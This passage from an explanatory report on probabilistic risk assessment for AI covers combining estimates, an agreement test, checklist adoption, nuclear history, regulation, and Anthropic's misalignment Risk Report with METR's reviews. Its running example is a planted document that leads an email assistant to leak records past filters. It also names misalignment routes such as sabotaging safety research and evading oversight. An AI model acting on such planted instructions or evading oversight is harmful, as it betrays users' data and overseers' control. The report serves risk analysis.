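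The geometric mean treats the three assessors' estimates as imprecise measurements of one quantity. A single extremely low estimate can pull it down. If the most optimistic assessor said one in a billion instead of 0.0006, the geometric mean would fall from 0.006 to about 0.00007. The arithmetic mean would hardly change, but it depends heavily on the highest estimate. Without the 0.06, the arithmetic mean would be only 0.0033.

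The arithmetic mean suits financial decisions because it averages the losses each assessor expects. SaferAI's equal weighting of its experts follows the same logic. The maximum suits a first screening, where overlooking a serious risk is worse than spending a few extra hours on a minor one.

The discussion matters more than the choice of rule. Suppose the assessors lay out their steps.

| Assessor | Planted | Followed | Missed | Product |
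|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.0006 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.006 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.06 |

The assessors agree about the attacker and disagree mostly about the outgoing checks. A withdraws the 1% figure, which came from the supplier's advertising. C has seen a similar filter miss half of all disguised records, and the others accept this as good evidence. But C has no evidence that the assistant would obey twice as many documents as it did in the tests, so C goes back to 0.2. C's estimate is now 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.03, which the team records. Taking the maximum without a discussion would have given 0.06, and the geometric mean would have hidden the problem with the filter.

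The rule of taking the team's maximum tends to produce higher scores in larger teams, and it can also count the same caution twice, because cautious assessors may already have raised their own estimates. Liao and colleagues found that some analysts gave no credit for the chance that operators would correct their own mistakes, because they preferred a cautious result. Assessors should give their best estimates and leave the caution to the final step, when the team takes the maximum.

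A detailed argument can also look better justified than it is. In the Joint Research Centre's exercise, the most detailed analyses tended to overlook the most important human errors, and Liao and colleagues found that more detailed analysis did not necessarily improve the numbers. A team should ask what evidence supports the disputed step and give no credit for the length of the explanation. It should also keep the original estimates in the log, since the recorded maximum doesn't show whether the others were close to it.

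### Running an agreement test

The company can measure agreement in an afternoon. It gives two assessors the same 20 written scenarios, with the same evidence, time frame and system description. The assessors separately mark each scenario as high (risk level 4 or above) or not high.

| | B: high | B: not high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: high | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| A: not high | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Total | 7 | 13 | 20 |

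They agree on 14 of the 20 scenarios, or 70%. Some of that agreement would occur even if both marked scenarios at random. Each calls 7 of 20 scenarios high, so by chance they would both say "high" in 0.35 × 0.35 = 12.25% of cases and both say "not high" in 0.65 × 0.65 = 42.25%, for a total of 54.5%. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the assessors achieved:

κ = (0.70 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545) ≈ 0.34

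A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. These assessors scored 0.34, about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

Kappa is most useful when high scores are rare. Suppose two assessors each mark one of 20 scenarios as high, but choose different ones. They agree on the other 18, or 90%, but chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, so kappa is about −0.05. They disagree about which scenario is dangerous, which is what the company most wanted to know.

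With only twenty scenarios, the 95% range around 0.34 runs from about −0.1 to 0.8, so the company can't tell from this test whether its assessors agree well or hardly at all. Eighty scenarios would halve the width of that range. The list of disputed scenarios is already useful, because each one gives the assessors something specific to discuss.

To test whether each assessor's verdicts are stable, the company can give the same assessors the same scenarios two months later, in a different order and without their earlier answers. If each assessor changes the verdict on five of the 20 scenarios, much of the disagreement between assessors may come from each person's own inconsistency. Clearer definitions might remove that inconsistency, but training assessors to think alike won't.

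Checking accuracy requires cases with known answers. The security team could hold back the results of a dozen finished tests and ask the assessors to estimate them, as Kirwan did with known error rates. This would check how well they estimate single steps, such as the share of emails the filter misses. It couldn't check their estimate of 0.006 for the yearly chance of a leak, because even if that estimate were exactly right, most years would pass without one.

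### Finding what to repair

A low kappa doesn't show why the assessors disagreed, but the company can find out by repeating the Joint Research Centre's three phases on a small scale. It first gives both assessors only the system description, then the same written scenarios, and finally the same scenarios with the steps and data sources filled in. If the assessors' results converge at one of these stages, the template lacks whatever the company added at that stage.

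| What the company observes | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The assessors write different scenarios | Different ideas of the system's boundary, or too short a search | Fix the scope and merge their lists before scoring |
| They split the same scenario into different steps | No rule for how finely to divide it | Provide a standard set of steps |
| They use the same steps but different numbers | Different data sources, or different rows of one table | Name the source and give an example of how to choose the row |
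| They rank scenarios the same way but choose different levels | No common starting point | Score three reference scenarios together first |
| One assessor is nearly always higher | Caution built into the estimates | Ask for a best estimate and a safety margin separately |

The causes in this table come from Boring and colleagues' and Liao and colleagues' explanations of why nuclear analysts disagree. Liao's team traced much of the disagreement to instructions that left decisions open, such as which steps to include in a timeline or when two factors overlap. Analysts also adapted a method in different ways when it had no place for something they considered important. Someone assessing an AI system who can't find a field for a skilled attacker may raise their estimate of the chance that the assistant obeys, while a colleague raises the estimate that the filter fails. With a separate field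 for the attacker's skill, both could record the concern in the same place.

After each repair, the company should repeat the test with new scenarios. With the old ones, the assessors might agree because they remember the discussion. The company should also monitor the accuracy test results, since the quickest way to raise kappa is to have everyone copy the most senior assessor, which would make the others' estimates worthless as a check.

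No fix will remove all disagreement between assessors. If one assessor expects attackers to start disguising records within the year and the other does not, clearer instructions won't resolve their disagreement. The log should then include both estimates, 0.03 and 0.006, and the development that would prove one of them wrong.

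## Why teams adopt a tool or stop using it

Logs, reassessments and agreement tests are useful only if a team keeps them up. It is not yet known whether teams keep using the PRA for AI workbook. The first version came out in October 2024, but no organisation appears to have published an assessment made with it, though companies may be using it privately. Wisakanto and colleagues plan to publish illustrative case studies, and PRA for AI's release page lists an upcoming one on a foundation model (a general-purpose model that other products build on). Better evidence on why people keep using such tools comes from other forms used in AI work and from surgery.

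### How reviewers received the workbook

Wisakanto and colleagues showed drafts to experts from established risk assessment fields, and report that these reviewers most liked breaking scenarios into steps, the rules for recording uncertainty, and tracing a pathway in both directions. The reviewers asked for calibration exercises to do before an assessment, more guidance on tools for particular aspects, and more detailed advice on threat modelling (working out who or what could cause harm, and how).

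This praise is weak evidence that teams will adopt the workbook. The designers chose which feedback to report, and they don't say how many reviewers would use the workbook themselves. They thank 37 people for feedback, many of them researchers in AI safety and governance. These reviewers can judge whether the method is sound, but an engineer facing a launch deadline might feel differently about filling in the workbook. The requests for practice exercises are more informative because they suggest that reviewers found the task difficult.

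Wisakanto and colleagues write that, besides the hours, an assessment requires specialists from several fields, consistent practices across teams, and assessors with no stake in the result. The assessment is also worse when a supplier keeps the model's architecture, training methods or test data secret. The company with the email assistant has four assessors and can see only prompts and activity logs, so it would be at a disadvantage on at least two of these points.

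### Checklists and toolkits for responsible AI

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of "responsible AI" work, the industry's term for efforts to make AI fair, transparent, private and safe. The studies date from 2019 to August 2025 and cover checklists, guidelines, documentation forms and software toolkits, such as packages that test a model for bias.

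Use of these tools has grown. In early studies, researchers often had to introduce the tools because many participants had never heard of them. Since 2023, many participants have said they already use them. Early studies also rarely found fairness checklists in daily use, but a 2024 study by Madaio and colleagues found data scientists and product managers rewriting checklist items and building them into their existing tools.

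Some people misuse the tools. In a 2023 study, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding what each one meant, then used the ones they picked to defend their model. In a 2020 study, data scientists trusted charts they did not fully understand and explained away suspicious behaviour by the model. The workbook can be misused in a similar way, because an assessor can look up a risk level without knowing what a conditional probability is.

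The most common complaint about the tools themselves, found in more than 100 of the 161 studies, is that they are too abstract. Only 19 of the studies proposed a tool for a particular application, field or stage. In a 2024 survey of over 1,000 executives, organisations struggled to apply guidelines from large technology companies, mainly because the guidelines did not match stages of their own development work.

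Several of those tools came from co-design, in which future users help design the form. Bogucka and colleagues (2024) developed an impact assessment template with AI developers and compliance specialists, and it was praised for matching the EU AI Act's requirements while remaining practical. That praise is encouraging, but people tend to like what they helped make, and praise in a workshop doesn't show that anyone was still using the template a year later. More templates are probably not the answer. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), a paper about involving developers who have little interest in responsible AI work, already describes an "abundance" of them.

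Of the 161 studies behind these findings, 106 used interviews, three observed people in their workplace, and two ran controlled experiments. Interviews can help explain why people dislike a form, but they cannot show how much changing it would help. Most of the studies also concern older predictive systems rather than generative AI. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft, which makes one of the best-known fairness toolkits.

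### How completely people fill in model cards

Counting the forms people fill in avoids relying on self-reports. The largest supply of these forms is on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Each model can have a model card, which describes its uses, performance and limits. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports that 67% of the models had a card and that the median card was about 238 words long.

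*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 of these cards. Over 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 60% listed uses the model is not suitable for, and only about 20% discussed interpretability, meaning how well people can explain the model's outputs.

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) scored 97,940 AI bills of materials, which are inventories of a model's components and documentation. The inventories were generated from Hugging Face pages, and their average score was 54 out of 100. The model-card documentation score correlated most strongly with the total, at 0.888. Some of that correlation is automatic, because the total includes the model-card score.

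Developers apparently fill in what they already have and skip what would take new thought. In the workbook's entry log, the system's name and version correspond to the architecture field, and anyone can copy them from a settings page. Known biases and sensitivity to assumptions correspond to the neglected fields, and a reviewer learns the most from them. The comparison is limited because many people who upload a model have no manager waiting for the model card, whereas a company could require complete forms. Requiring them can backfire, though, as hospitals in Ontario seem to have found.

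### The surgical safety checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested it in eight hospitals in eight countries. The results led many governments to require or encourage it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) studied what happened when a whole province adopted such checklists. Both studies compared patients before and after checklists were introduced, without a control group.

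| | Pilot hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65%, not significant |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82%, not significant |
| Reason for using the checklist | Part of a WHO programme | The health ministry made hospitals report their use publicly |
| Measure of use | Share of patients who received all six of a set of safety steps: 34.2% to 56.7% | Hospitals' own reports: 99% or 100% at nearly all large community hospitals |

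The Ontario study was large enough to rule out an effect the size of the pilot's. Its odds ratio for death was 0.91, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03. The checklist may therefore have cut the odds of death by up to a fifth, or had no effect, but it almost certainly did not halve them.

Differences between the patients explain some of the gap. About 61% of the Ontario operations were outpatient procedures, compared with about 10% in the pilot, so there were fewer deaths to prevent. But this cannot explain all of it, because deaths among Ontario's inpatients fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%, which was also not statistically significant.

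The pilot hospitals also had a lot of help adopting the checklist. Each had a local project leader, the administration's support and a full-time data collector. Haynes and colleagues first measured each hospital's performance and told its local leader where it fell short. They then sent a training video, held a teleconference with the local team and visited in person. Each hospital adjusted the checklist to its own routine and started using it in one to four operating rooms.

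In Ontario, 97 of the 101 hospitals ran some special programme or training when they introduced the checklist, so a lack of training probably doesn't explain the province's result, though the quality of the training may have varied. Urbach and colleagues note that only studies with team training or a broader safety system had found effects as large as the pilot's, but even good training does not guarantee such effects. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes a US study with team training, monitoring and coaching. In that study, infections after colorectal surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, while the death rate stayed at about 1%.

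Another possibility is that Ontario's staff completed the form without doing the work. Lucian Leape of Harvard wrote an editorial on the study, and The Hospitalist ran the headline *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. Even with all their support, the pilot hospitals completed the six safety steps for only 57% of patients. Ontario's figure measures something different and dates from 2013, after the study period. Still, a reported rate of 100% probably reflects how hospitals reported compliance more than what staff did in surgery.

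The pilot may also have overstated the benefit. In its four high-income hospitals, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a difference that chance could explain. *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation*, a study of a Chilean hospital where the odds of death fell by almost 30%, suggests that the checklist helps most where care has more room to improve. The dispute isn't settled, and a commentary published by Longwoods objects to the Ontario study's methods, although one of the commentary's writers had helped introduce the checklist across Canada.

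These results suggest that the pilot's benefit came partly from the support around the checklist and partly from weak starting conditions, and that the form alone did little. An AI team that receives only a workbook and a deadline is closer to Ontario's position than to the pilot's. It also has more difficulty telling whether the tool works. Surgeons can count deaths within 30 days, but a company with a 0.006 yearly chance of a leak would wait an average of 167 years to see one.

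### Factors that affect use

Time is among the best-documented obstacles. More than 120 of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed mention that companies give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. In studies from 2024 and 2025, practitioners said that short deadlines had limited them to superficial checks. The complaint is widespread, but nobody has measured how much an extra day improves an assessment.

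The evidence for **skill** as a factor is equally broad. More than 120 studies found that even people assigned to this work lacked expertise or training, and several surveys ranked this lack as the biggest obstacle. People who have a tool but not the knowledge behind it can also misuse it, as has happened with fairness measures.

There is less evidence that **access to system details** affects adoption, and it comes mainly from interviews. Companies that build products on someone else's model often can't see how the supplier designed it, while the supplier can't see the product's user data. Assessors who have to write "unknown" in many fields will probably lose interest, but this is a judgement. A company can reduce the problem by asking the supplier for the details before signing the contract.

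**Fit with release decisions** matters because an assessment that arrives after the launch date is fixed can change very little. Deng and colleagues describe leaving the work until just before or even after deployment as a typical way to fail, and they recommend building it into product reviews and launch approvals. Similarly, two of the surgical checklist's three stages come while the team can still stop. This evidence suggests that timing matters, but neither example separates its effect from that of other factors.

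**Management backing** was a condition for joining the surgical pilot, so all eight hospitals had it and the study cannot show what would have happened without it. Interviews suggest that it helps. In one study, fairness testing had become "habitual" for some developers, especially where their organisation supported them in learning the toolkits. Start-ups have more trouble than large companies because they tend to drop work that doesn't help them survive the year.

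**How easy the software is to use** probably affects whether people start more than whether they continue. Practitioners praise toolkits for saving them from building everything themselves, but many report a steep learning curve. The workbook has no published usability test, and its assessors have to move between a catalogue, several tables and a log.

There is little direct evidence that **visible use of the results** encourages teams to adopt a tool or keep using it. In two studies, work on explaining models' outputs gained support inside companies once customers asked for it. The pilot hospitals received feedback on their own weaknesses before they saw the checklist, and this may have helped convince staff that the checklist had a purpose. Assessors will probably take more care over an entry if the last one led to a better mail filter, but no study has tested this.

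**Fear of legal exposure** can encourage or discourage the use of a tool. Practitioners often cite the risk of breaking a regulation to persuade managers to pay for the work, and even the prospect of new rules has led companies to create roles and policies. But the company's log includes an admission that nobody has tested the outgoing checks with disguised records, which a lawyer might prefer to leave out. It is unknown how often this fear leads people to write vague entries. Deng and colleagues also cite research by Edelman on US discrimination law and by Waldman on privacy, which found that firms can respond to vague legal duties by adopting procedures that courts accept as diligence, without changing what they do in practice. Legal pressure therefore seems more likely to make firms adopt forms than to improve what people write in them.

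**Pay and promotion** tied to shipping would give assessors and managers a reason to keep risk scores low. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that bad incentives could seriously damage the quality of estimates. The evidence for this is indirect. Practitioners report that leaders resist safety work when it would delay a launch, and that some colleagues avoid such work in favor of better-resourced projects. Studies also found that some companies had made good documentation part of employees' performance targets, which kept employees doing it. No study in the review is known to have compared teams under different bonus schemes, so the case for separating an assessor's bonus from the launch date rests mostly on common sense, but the change is easy to make.

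### Signs of box-ticking

Many practitioners in these studies fear that their own processes are becoming "check-the-box" exercises. Ontario's figures show why a completion rate can't reveal this, but the company can look for four other signs.

| Sign | Measure | Result that calls for a closer look |
|---|---|---|
| Copied entries | Share of entries whose evidence field names a test, log or document specific to this system | Below half |
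| Logs completed after the decision | Share of entries created or substantially changed after the approval, according to the file's version history | Above one in ten |
| Uniform scores | Share of entries with the most common risk level, and whether scores change in test scenarios that should be higher or lower | Above 80%, or no change in the test scenarios |
| No decision ever changed | Share of releases that the assessment delayed, limited or stopped | None in a dozen |

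These measures and limits are judgements, and a company should adjust them after its first few assessments. Each sign can have an innocent cause. Ten entries may repeat an assumption because they rely on the same mail filter, and an edit made after approval may just correct a spelling mistake.

Uniform scores are the hardest to interpret, because most of the assistant's risks may really be at level 3. To check whether assessors are calculating their scores, a team can ask them to score the planted document again as if the outgoing checks were switched off. The chance of a leak then rises to 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, and the risk level should rise to 4. An assessor who still enters 3 is probably not doing the calculation.

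The last sign is stronger evidence when it covers more releases. If a useful assessment would change one release in five, the chance that 12 in a row go through unchanged is 0.8¹², or about 7%. If it would change only one in ten, the chance is 28%, so a dozen unchanged releases are weak evidence that the assessment isn't useful. To keep the count accurate, the manager can write down a provisional decision before reading the assessment. Otherwise, the manager can easily believe afterwards that they would have added the extra safeguard anyway.

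The company should also check how complete the entries are. In *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025), four people read the cards of 500 models and marked each of 39 elements as fully available, partly available or missing. An element counted as only partly available if, for example, the reader had to follow a link to find the information. Two colleagues could each mark the eight required items in 15 of the company's log entries the same way, making 120 marks per person. This would expose blank fields and evasive answers, but a copied entry would count as complete, so the other checks would still be needed.

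### A trial introduction

The company can try out the workbook on its email assistant before deciding whether to use it elsewhere.

| Step | What the company does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pilot on one system | Reviews how it approved its last few releases, then assesses only the assistant | Some evidence: the surgical pilot began with a baseline and a few operating rooms |
| 2. Train | Has the assessors score practice scenarios with known answers | Some evidence: skill shortages are well documented, but the surgical results on training are mixed |
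| 3. Name an owner | Gives one person the time and authority to run the assessment and follow it up | Some evidence: every pilot hospital had a local leader, but no study tested this separately |
| 4. Tie it to a release decision | Sets a date for the assessment before the approval meeting, and has the manager respond to it in writing | Mostly judgement, supported by interviews |
| 5. Review | Decides after two assessments whether to keep, shorten or drop the workbook | Judgement |

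The order of these steps is also a judgement. Training comes after the choice of system so that the practice scenarios can resemble the real ones. The owner should take part in the training.

The pilot should test the form as well as the assistant. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026) presents a worksheet for describing uses of AI, which researchers revised after trying it out with experts in healthcare, content moderation and intelligence analysis. In *PASTA* (2026), a study of a tool that checks AI systems against several policies, 12 participants evaluated systems they had worked on themselves, which is more realistic than using an invented case. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) includes interview questions the company could borrow, such as how much expertise a framework demands and how easily users can recover from errors. The pilot should also record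 the hours spent on each entry and the fields where people got stuck. These notes will be more useful than any average because there are only four assessors.

The owner needs enough authority to delay a launch, or at least direct access to someone who can. A junior employee who only asks colleagues for missing entries would have the same job as Ontario's checklist coordinators, who recorded whether each team had completed the form.

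Tying release decisions to the assessment gives it influence, but also gives people a reason to adjust the estimates in their favor. Suppose the company blocks any release with a risk level of 4, and new tests show that the assistant follows the instructions in 40% of planted documents. The chance of a leak is then 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.012, which scores 4. If someone lowers the chance that an outsider plants a document from 0.3 to 0.24, which nobody could prove wrong, the result is 0.0096 and the score drops to 3. It is safer for a score of 4 to trigger a discussion of the evidence than an automatic block. The manager can still approve the release, but has to write down why and what would reverse the decision.

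The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* suggests reassessing risks after the alpha and beta releases (early trial versions), so the company could schedule its reviews then. By then, it will have two sets of entries, the manager's provisional and final decisions, and a record of the hours spent. If the assessment led the company to restrict the assistant's email access or test the filter properly, it has good reason to use the workbook for a second system. If people filled in only the easy fields, the owner should find out whether they lacked time, knowledge or information, and fix that before adding more systems. If the assessors did careful work that changed nothing, the assistant may pose too little risk to need this tool, and the UK toolkit's shorter form would be enough.

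## What regulators require and what AI companies do

No law requires the company with the email assistant to use the PRA for AI workbook. But the European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require developers of the most advanced AI models to assess or manage catastrophic risks and report how they do it. None of these laws requires a numerical probability or a standard template. US nuclear power was at a similar stage in the 1970s, and PRA became routine there without anyone imposing a template.

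### How PRA became routine in US nuclear power

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Its executive summary compared the danger from 100 reactors with that from meteorites, which made the summary easy to criticize. In 1978 a review group appointed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and led by the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the study's use of event trees and fault trees. But the group found the error ranges far too narrow and could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable.

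Two months later, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, but the discredited study had found that small leaks and operator errors contributed more to the risk. The accident's investigators urged the NRC to use the method more.

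| Year | Step | What drove it |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | The NRC asked every operator to search its plants for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident. It accepted other methods, but nearly all operators chose PRA. | The regulator's request |
| 1995 | In a policy statement, the NRC committed itself to using PRA in all its regulatory work, as far as methods and data allowed, alongside its existing safety rules. | The regulator's policy |
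| 1998 | New guidance let operators use PRA to justify changes to their licences, such as more time to repair equipment while the reactor runs. | Usefulness to operators |
| Late 1990s | Engineers from other plants began to review each operator's PRA. | Usefulness, since the NRC trusted a reviewed PRA more |
| 1999 | An amended rule made operators assess the added risk before they carry out maintenance. | A rule, though it did not name PRA |
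| 2002 | The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published the first common standard for these assessments. | Both |

The NRC requires a PRA for newer reactor designs but has never generally required one for older plants. The older plants' operators kept their PRAs up to date largely because doing so saved money. Under the 1998 guidance, for example, a change that adds less than one in a million per year to the chance of core damage counts as very small, and an operator who can show this has a good case for approval.

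The common standard for nuclear probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) came 27 years after the first large study. It lists what an assessment has to cover but leaves the choice of method open. AI developers could also start with practice and set a standard later, but they lack the nuclear operators' motive because they are subject to few strict and expensive engineering rules. Nuclear plants already had such rules, and a good PRA could earn operators some relief from them.

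### What the AI rules ask for

The most detailed requirements are in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Its safety chapter covers "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. The experts who led the drafting, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, call the Code a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act. Developers can show compliance in other ways, according to the same site's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to model providers and not to AI systems, so the company with the email assistant falls outside it.

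Measure 3.3 of the Code calls for developers to model each systemic risk with methods that are at least "state of the art". The next measure calls for them to estimate the probability and severity of the harm. They can give the estimate as a score, a matrix or a distribution, in numbers or in words, so describing the probability as "unlikely" would be enough.

Developers then put the results into a model report for the Commission's AI Office, in which they must explain why they consider the risk acceptable. The Code lists the report's contents but provides no template. The EU does prescribe a template for an easier subject, the public summary of a model's training data.

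Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code does not define "state of the art" in risk modelling. *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, addresses this problem. The Future Society's summary of the paper (2026) lists three questions that the Act and the Code leave open: what makes a practice state of the art, who has to take part in deciding, and how to settle competing claims. The paper treats the state of the art as the product of a continuing process among a wide group of experts.

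This is sensible, because any fixed list of approved methods would soon be out of date. But until such a process exists, a developer cannot know whether the workbook, SaferAI's six steps or its own method would qualify. The process also needs safeguards against conflicts of interest. The paper's 17 authors include Wisakanto, who helped design the workbook, and Papadatos of SaferAI. Both are experts, but each has ties to a method that the process could approve.

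California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. This is severity level 2 in the workbook. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess such risks, along with summaries of the assessments. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, explains that the law lets companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence because they hold most of the expertise. Government bodies then have the power to check the companies' claims. New York's RAISE Act similarly requires large developers to disclose a safety framework for severe harms, such as AI-assisted work on bioweapons, and to report critical safety incidents.

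| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main documents | Safety framework, and a report on each model | Safety framework, and summaries of risk assessments | Safety framework, and incident reports |
| Likelihood | An estimate, in numbers or words | No set form | No set form |
| Method | "State of the art", undefined | The developer's choice | The developer's choice |
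| Standard risk template | No | No | No |

Developers writing a framework can start from an example by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is based mainly on the Code and has placeholders to fill in, and anyone may copy it. It helps a company describe its risk process, but the company still has to choose a way of estimating the risks.

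### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

Because so much is left open, companies' reports show how they interpret the task. One of the most elaborate is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which is 186 pages long and covers the company's models as of 15 July. Its longest argument is about misalignment, roughly the possibility that a model acts in ways its developers would object to if they fully understood them. Anthropic considers eight ways this could lead to catastrophe, such as a model sabotaging safety research.

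The argument has the same shape as a small PRA. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outline that a reader posted on the forum LessWrong, sets out the formula:

expected harm = chance that the misalignment occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that nobody prevents

Anthropic applies it to three kinds of misalignment and rates the factors in words.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance | Harm | Share not prevented |
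|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, in many situations | Very low (Claim 3) | Not rated | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, only in particular situations | Low, rated together with harm (Claim 4) | See left | Low (Claim 5) |

Three more claims support the table. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to be good at evading oversight, Claim 7 is that the list of eight routes is sufficient, and Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

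Numbering the claims is useful because it makes the argument much easier to challenge. The LessWrong outline singles out sub-claim 3.2 as weak. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts Claim 1 for now but rejects Claims 6 and 7. Anthropic acknowledges that if Claim 1 is false, many of the others fail too, so it makes sense to test Claim 1 first.

The likelihood terms are the weak part. The headings use five grades, from "very unlikely" through "somewhat unlikely" to "likely", but neither the headings nor the LessWrong outline gives a number for any of them. The definitions Mowshowitz discusses cover terms such as "pervasive" and "severe", but not "unlikely" or "low".

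This matters because Anthropic combines the words as if they were numbers. One part of Claim 5 has four steps: a misaligned model would likely make several attempts, some would likely happen where Anthropic is watching, Anthropic would likely notice at least one, and it would likely prevent the harm. As in the planted-document scenario, the chances multiply, so the whole chain has an 81% chance (0.95⁴) if "likely" means 95%, but only 24% if it means 70%. At 24%, something else might still prevent the harm, but the argument would no longer show that prevention is likely. If the four steps are equally likely, each needs a chance of more than about 84% for the chain to be more likely than not.

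Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the company's rating for misalignment had risen from "very low" in February 2026 to "low" by August. That change could mean the risk doubled or increased a hundredfold. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's claims implied a rating of "very low" for the eight routes, but the company chose "low" because it had become less certain. The new rating may therefore reflect more uncertainty about the estimate as well as more danger.

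### What outside reviewers concluded

METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

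The reviewers thus accepted the rating but rejected much of the support for it. The two ratings alone don't show this disagreement. It will matter when models become more capable, because a "low" rating based on good safeguards might still hold, but one based on limited capability would not.

METR has also reviewed the discussion of a separate danger, the automation of AI research, in Anthropic's February and August reports. The three reviews differed greatly in what METR could see and publish.

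| Review | What METR saw | Control over publication | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research, February report | Five passages missing from the public version, a draft internal review, and answers to over two dozen questions | No specific redactions | The section did not adequately support its conclusion |
| Misalignment, August report | The internal version of the report only | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but did neither | Risk probably low, but the report is inadequate for ruling out misalignment |
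| Automated research, August report | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had | Risk low, but the models may have crossed an early warning threshold |

The first row comes from METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* and the last from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The disagreement in the last row is about a threshold that Anthropic writes for itself and had reworded since its previous report. Mowshowitz finds the new wording acceptable but expects companies to adjust such thresholds when a model that seems harmless crosses one.

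More access did not lead to more public evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published with the last of these reviews, states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its broad conclusions and a table describing the important evidence it had to leave out, but outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning behind those conclusions.

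### How other developers report

For its November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind assessed whether the model had reached a "critical capability level" in each area of danger, such as cyberattacks. Reaching one would call for stronger safeguards. The company concluded that the model had reached none. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 also uses capability thresholds, called "High" and "Critical".

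An outsider can check a claim about a threshold more easily than a claim about expected harm, because the threshold claim depends mostly on test results. Jackson and colleagues object that these tests show whether a capability exists, not how probable or severe the resulting harm would be. A model just below the threshold that is available to millions of people could be more dangerous than one just above it that only a few researchers can use.

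The companies also define severe harm differently. OpenAI's framework sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In the workbook, that is at least one severity level above the threshold in California's SB 53, which is 50 deaths or $1 billion. An event that killed 200 people would be a catastrophe under SB 53 but would fall below OpenAI's threshold. Nobody can use these documents to tell whether Anthropic's models are riskier than OpenAI's or Google's.

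The companies' policies are easier to compare. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares five developers' frameworks with the Code's measures, such as naming who is responsible for each risk. Its table also has columns for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, but lists no framework for them. Such a comparison shows what companies have promised, but is little evidence of how dangerous their models are.

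Another way to get comparable results is for one outsider to assess several companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR used the same one-month window for each company. The pilot needed no law or common form, but it depended on the companies' consent.

### Whether to require one template

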